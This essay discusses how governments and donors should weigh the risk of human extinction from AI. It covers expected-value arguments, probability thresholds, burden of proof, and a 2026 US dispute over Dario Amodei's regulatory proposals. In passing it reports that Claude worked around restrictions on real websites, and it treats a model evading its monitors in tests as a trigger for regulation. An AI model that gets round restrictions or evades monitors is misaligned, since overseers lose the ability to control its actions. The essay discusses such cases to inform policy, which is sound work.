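Roache's answer leads to a harder problem, because anyone who wants to direct effort to what is most valuable has to rank dangers. Many people who fund work on existential risk do so by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. *Democratising Risk* describes how this favours existential risks once future people count. One low estimate, which assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth, is that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save, on average,

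10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10 million future lives,

ten times as many as a programme that was certain to save a million people today. Bostrom has suggested that a civilisation spread across the universe could run 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. With that figure, a reduction of one in 10⁵⁰ would be worth 100 million lives. Nobody could tell such a reduction from no effect at all, or from a slight increase in the risk.

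Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. By this reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, preventing it must come first whatever the evidence. Personal judgment is most harmful in this case, because a guess about a probability too small to measure can outweigh everything people know about malaria or floods.

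Cremer and Kemp suggest a minimum probability or a plausibility test to prevent this. A minimum probability is simple, but whether a danger meets it depends on how people describe the danger. Suppose donors ignore anything less likely than one in a million per century. They would ignore a thousand separate hazards with a probability of one in two million each, although together these carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000. Someone could also get a hazard below the minimum by stating its probability per year. A plausibility test avoids these problems, but people will disagree about whether AI passes it.

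The argument about tiny probabilities matters less for AI than it seems. Most published estimates are far above any sensible cutoff for ignoring a risk, and their implications are large even for someone who ignores future generations. The table assumes that extinction would kill 8 billion people, and that a $100 million programme would lower the risk by a thousandth of its size.

| Probability of extinction through AI | Expected deaths | Lives the programme saves, on average | Cost per life |
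|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts, 2022) | 240 million | 240,000 | About $420 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, 2022) | 30 million | 30,000 | About $3,300 |
| One in a million (a firm sceptic) | 8,000 | 8 | $12.5 million |

The AI experts and the superforecasters could both reasonably fund the programme, despite their different estimates. The sceptic would probably spend the money elsewhere. The sceptic disagrees with the other two groups about whether the probability is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million, and taking a view about simulated people would not resolve that disagreement.

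The table also assumes that the programme removes a thousandth of the risk, a figure at least as uncertain as the risk itself. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that a policymaker needs to know what difference an action makes. People can estimate how dangerous asteroids would be if nobody acted. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable anyway because customers want that. A probability of doom on its own therefore doesn't show how much safety work the forecaster assumed.

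People who disagree widely about the size of risks can still rank them in the same order. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction from AI at about 5.5 times the risk from nuclear war, and superforecasters put it at about 5 times. A donor choosing between the two dangers would have received the same advice from both groups. That advice could still be bad if both groups shared a bias, and money may do more good against the smaller danger if people know better how to reduce it. Donors who distrust the numbers can also divide their money between several dangers, whereas a legislature voting on a ban must either pass it or reject it.

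### What a government owes its citizens

Private donors can act on a hunch because they spend their own money. Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a stricter standard, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster has to explain it to the officials.

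The greater the burden a policy imposes, the more it needs an explanation, especially when some people bear much more of that burden than others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and modify. A government would be asking the people and companies that benefit from these models to give them up because of a danger that may never arise.

Numbers can also make a weak justification look strong. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves optimists. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers and that policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply collect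 researchers' estimates.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, and place the burden of proof on those who call for them. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny as high ones if people ever used them to justify restrictive policies. In 2007, Nordmann had complained that Bostrom and Ord reversed the burden of proof by asking critics of enhancing human intelligence to show that they weren't simply attached to the way things are.

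Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that this is also a forecast about a catastrophe nobody has observed, and that if such forecasts are too unreliable to justify a ban, they are also too unreliable to rule one out. The reader agreed that a policy should do some good if the risk is negligible, but wanted it to also do some good if the risk is high. Few policies would pass both tests, and a government that adopts only measures suited to a small risk is in effect betting that the risk is small.

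The legitimacy argument can also support restrictions. People who live near a chemical plant have not agreed to the danger it poses, and they can reasonably reject its owner's assurance that an explosion is unlikely. If AI developers might be exposing everyone to a serious risk, they owe the public an explanation too. Governments already put the burden of proof on the maker in some industries. A company usually has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful.

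The comparison with medicine is limited because a drug company can meet the burden of proof by running a trial, while there is no accepted test for showing that an AI more capable than people is safe. A government that demanded such proof might be imposing a permanent ban without saying so. Whoever carries the burden of proof when evidence is scarce will usually lose, so the choice of who carries it largely settles the policy. That choice depends on whether people think it worse to lose the benefits of AI or to suffer the harm, which is a question for voters more than for forecasters.

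### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Some commentators dismiss extinction through AI because they consider it improbable. In *Big bang, low bar* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues in response that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He considers this a basic principle of risk management and thinks even well-qualified people have overlooked it in recent debates about AI.

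Suppose that one accident would kill 8,000 people and another would kill 8 billion, and that preventing either would cost the same. If only the number of deaths matters, the two accidents deserve equal priority only if the larger one is a million times less probable. Someone who ignores the smaller accident when its probability is one in a thousand can ignore the larger one only if its probability is no more than one in a billion. A sceptic therefore has to argue that extinction through AI is extraordinarily unlikely, not just unlikely.

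Uncertainty about the probability doesn't remove this burden. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should treat it as 1% when deciding what to do. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that nobody has grounds for those even odds either, and that without such grounds the average is as arbitrary as the figures behind it. But a government that does nothing is also acting on an implicit view of the odds.

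Price's principle doesn't settle what people should do about a danger they can't ignore. Monitoring AI systems takes few resources, so even a small probability of disaster justifies it. Halting AI development would sacrifice far more, possibly including medical discoveries that would have saved lives, so it requires a higher probability of disaster or good evidence that the halt would work. Without a lower limit on probability, the principle would also lead back to Pascal's wager, because people can always imagine a worse disaster.

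### Waiting for evidence

Governments could avoid relying on disputed probabilities by acting only on evidence. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should follow scientific understanding rather than hype. They also wanted policy to produce evidence faster, for instance by getting companies to disclose more about their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test their systems.

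The same year, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues still wanted governments to act on evidence. They argued that regulation should first aim to find and study the risks, and proposed 15 goals for doing so.

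The two papers therefore recommend many of the same first steps for governments. They differ more over what a lack of evidence means. Finding no evidence of a danger is reassuring when people have looked thoroughly, but much less so when companies hold most of the relevant information and need not share it. Requiring them to share it is easy to justify to citizens, because it costs little and is useful whether the risk of extinction is 10% or one in a million. If the disclosures reveal nothing alarming, they strengthen the case against stricter rules.

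Waiting for clear evidence before acting works less well for dangers that arrive suddenly. If the first clear evidence that people can't control an AI system is that they have lost control of it, governments that wait for that evidence will act too late. Smaller failures may come earlier, as when Claude worked around restrictions on real websites, but governments have to decide in advance how many such failures would justify action.

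### Who gains from the rules?

In a current dispute in the United States, an argument about AI risk has quickly become an argument about motives. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published proposals for a law on the most advanced AI. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or releases. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates, and Sacks meant that giant companies could afford to follow the rules while startups could not.

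In October 2025, Sacks had already accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering", as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. He returned to the charge in September 2026, after Amodei first called for a slower pace, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He said they could face huge legal claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already prefer predictable models. If their unreleased systems were frightening enough, he wrote, they should simply slow down, since the two companies set the pace themselves.

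The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that incumbents like Anthropic are the ones who benefit. It also questions the independence of METR, which tests AI systems. It says part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister.

As a reply to the claim that AI is dangerous, this commits the genetic fallacy unless Sacks can show that Amodei would have said the same if AI were safe. The evidence for that is weak. Amodei recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed. The journalist Reed Albergotti judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark were not faking their concern. That is one reporter's impression,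 and sincere people can also profit from their beliefs. Albergotti quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company hypocritical for building AI anyway.

Sacks's argument from financial interest also applies to him. He is a venture capitalist, and people who invest in young companies generally gain from lighter rules. That interest doesn't refute his view of AI, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute Amodei's.

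Interests do matter for the design of the rules. Sacks's best argument is about fixed costs, and it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while one with $10 million spends half. Legislators can check such figures and exempt small developers. Clark has said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. Exemptions have a drawback, though, because safety advocates have long warned that users can strip the safeguards from small models they download. METR's connections, if the account is right, are also a reason for a government to choose its own evaluators, but they aren't evidence about whether an AI system is dangerous.

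Sacks's challenge to slow down voluntarily is a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic has partly met it. According to VandeHei and Allen, Amodei wrote that the company had recently postponed releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. For any further slowdown, he wants a law that binds every company. Such a law would also suit a company that wants to keep its lead, so outsiders can't tell from his preference whether worry or self-interest motivates him.

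Congress may soon have to judge the proposals on their merits. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it. Legislators would not need to agree on a probability of extinction first. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern it.

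His proposals also depend on the estimates to different degrees. Risk assessments and audits would produce evidence that both sides lack, and are worth having at almost any estimate above zero. A wait of two or three months between models is more burdensome, and the case for it rests on the belief that AI systems might improve one another faster than people can check them. The power to stop a company from training a model most needs the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. A law could meet part of that demand by tying the power to things inspectors can observe, such as a model evading its monitors in repeated tests. A company could then contest the finding without having to disprove someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.
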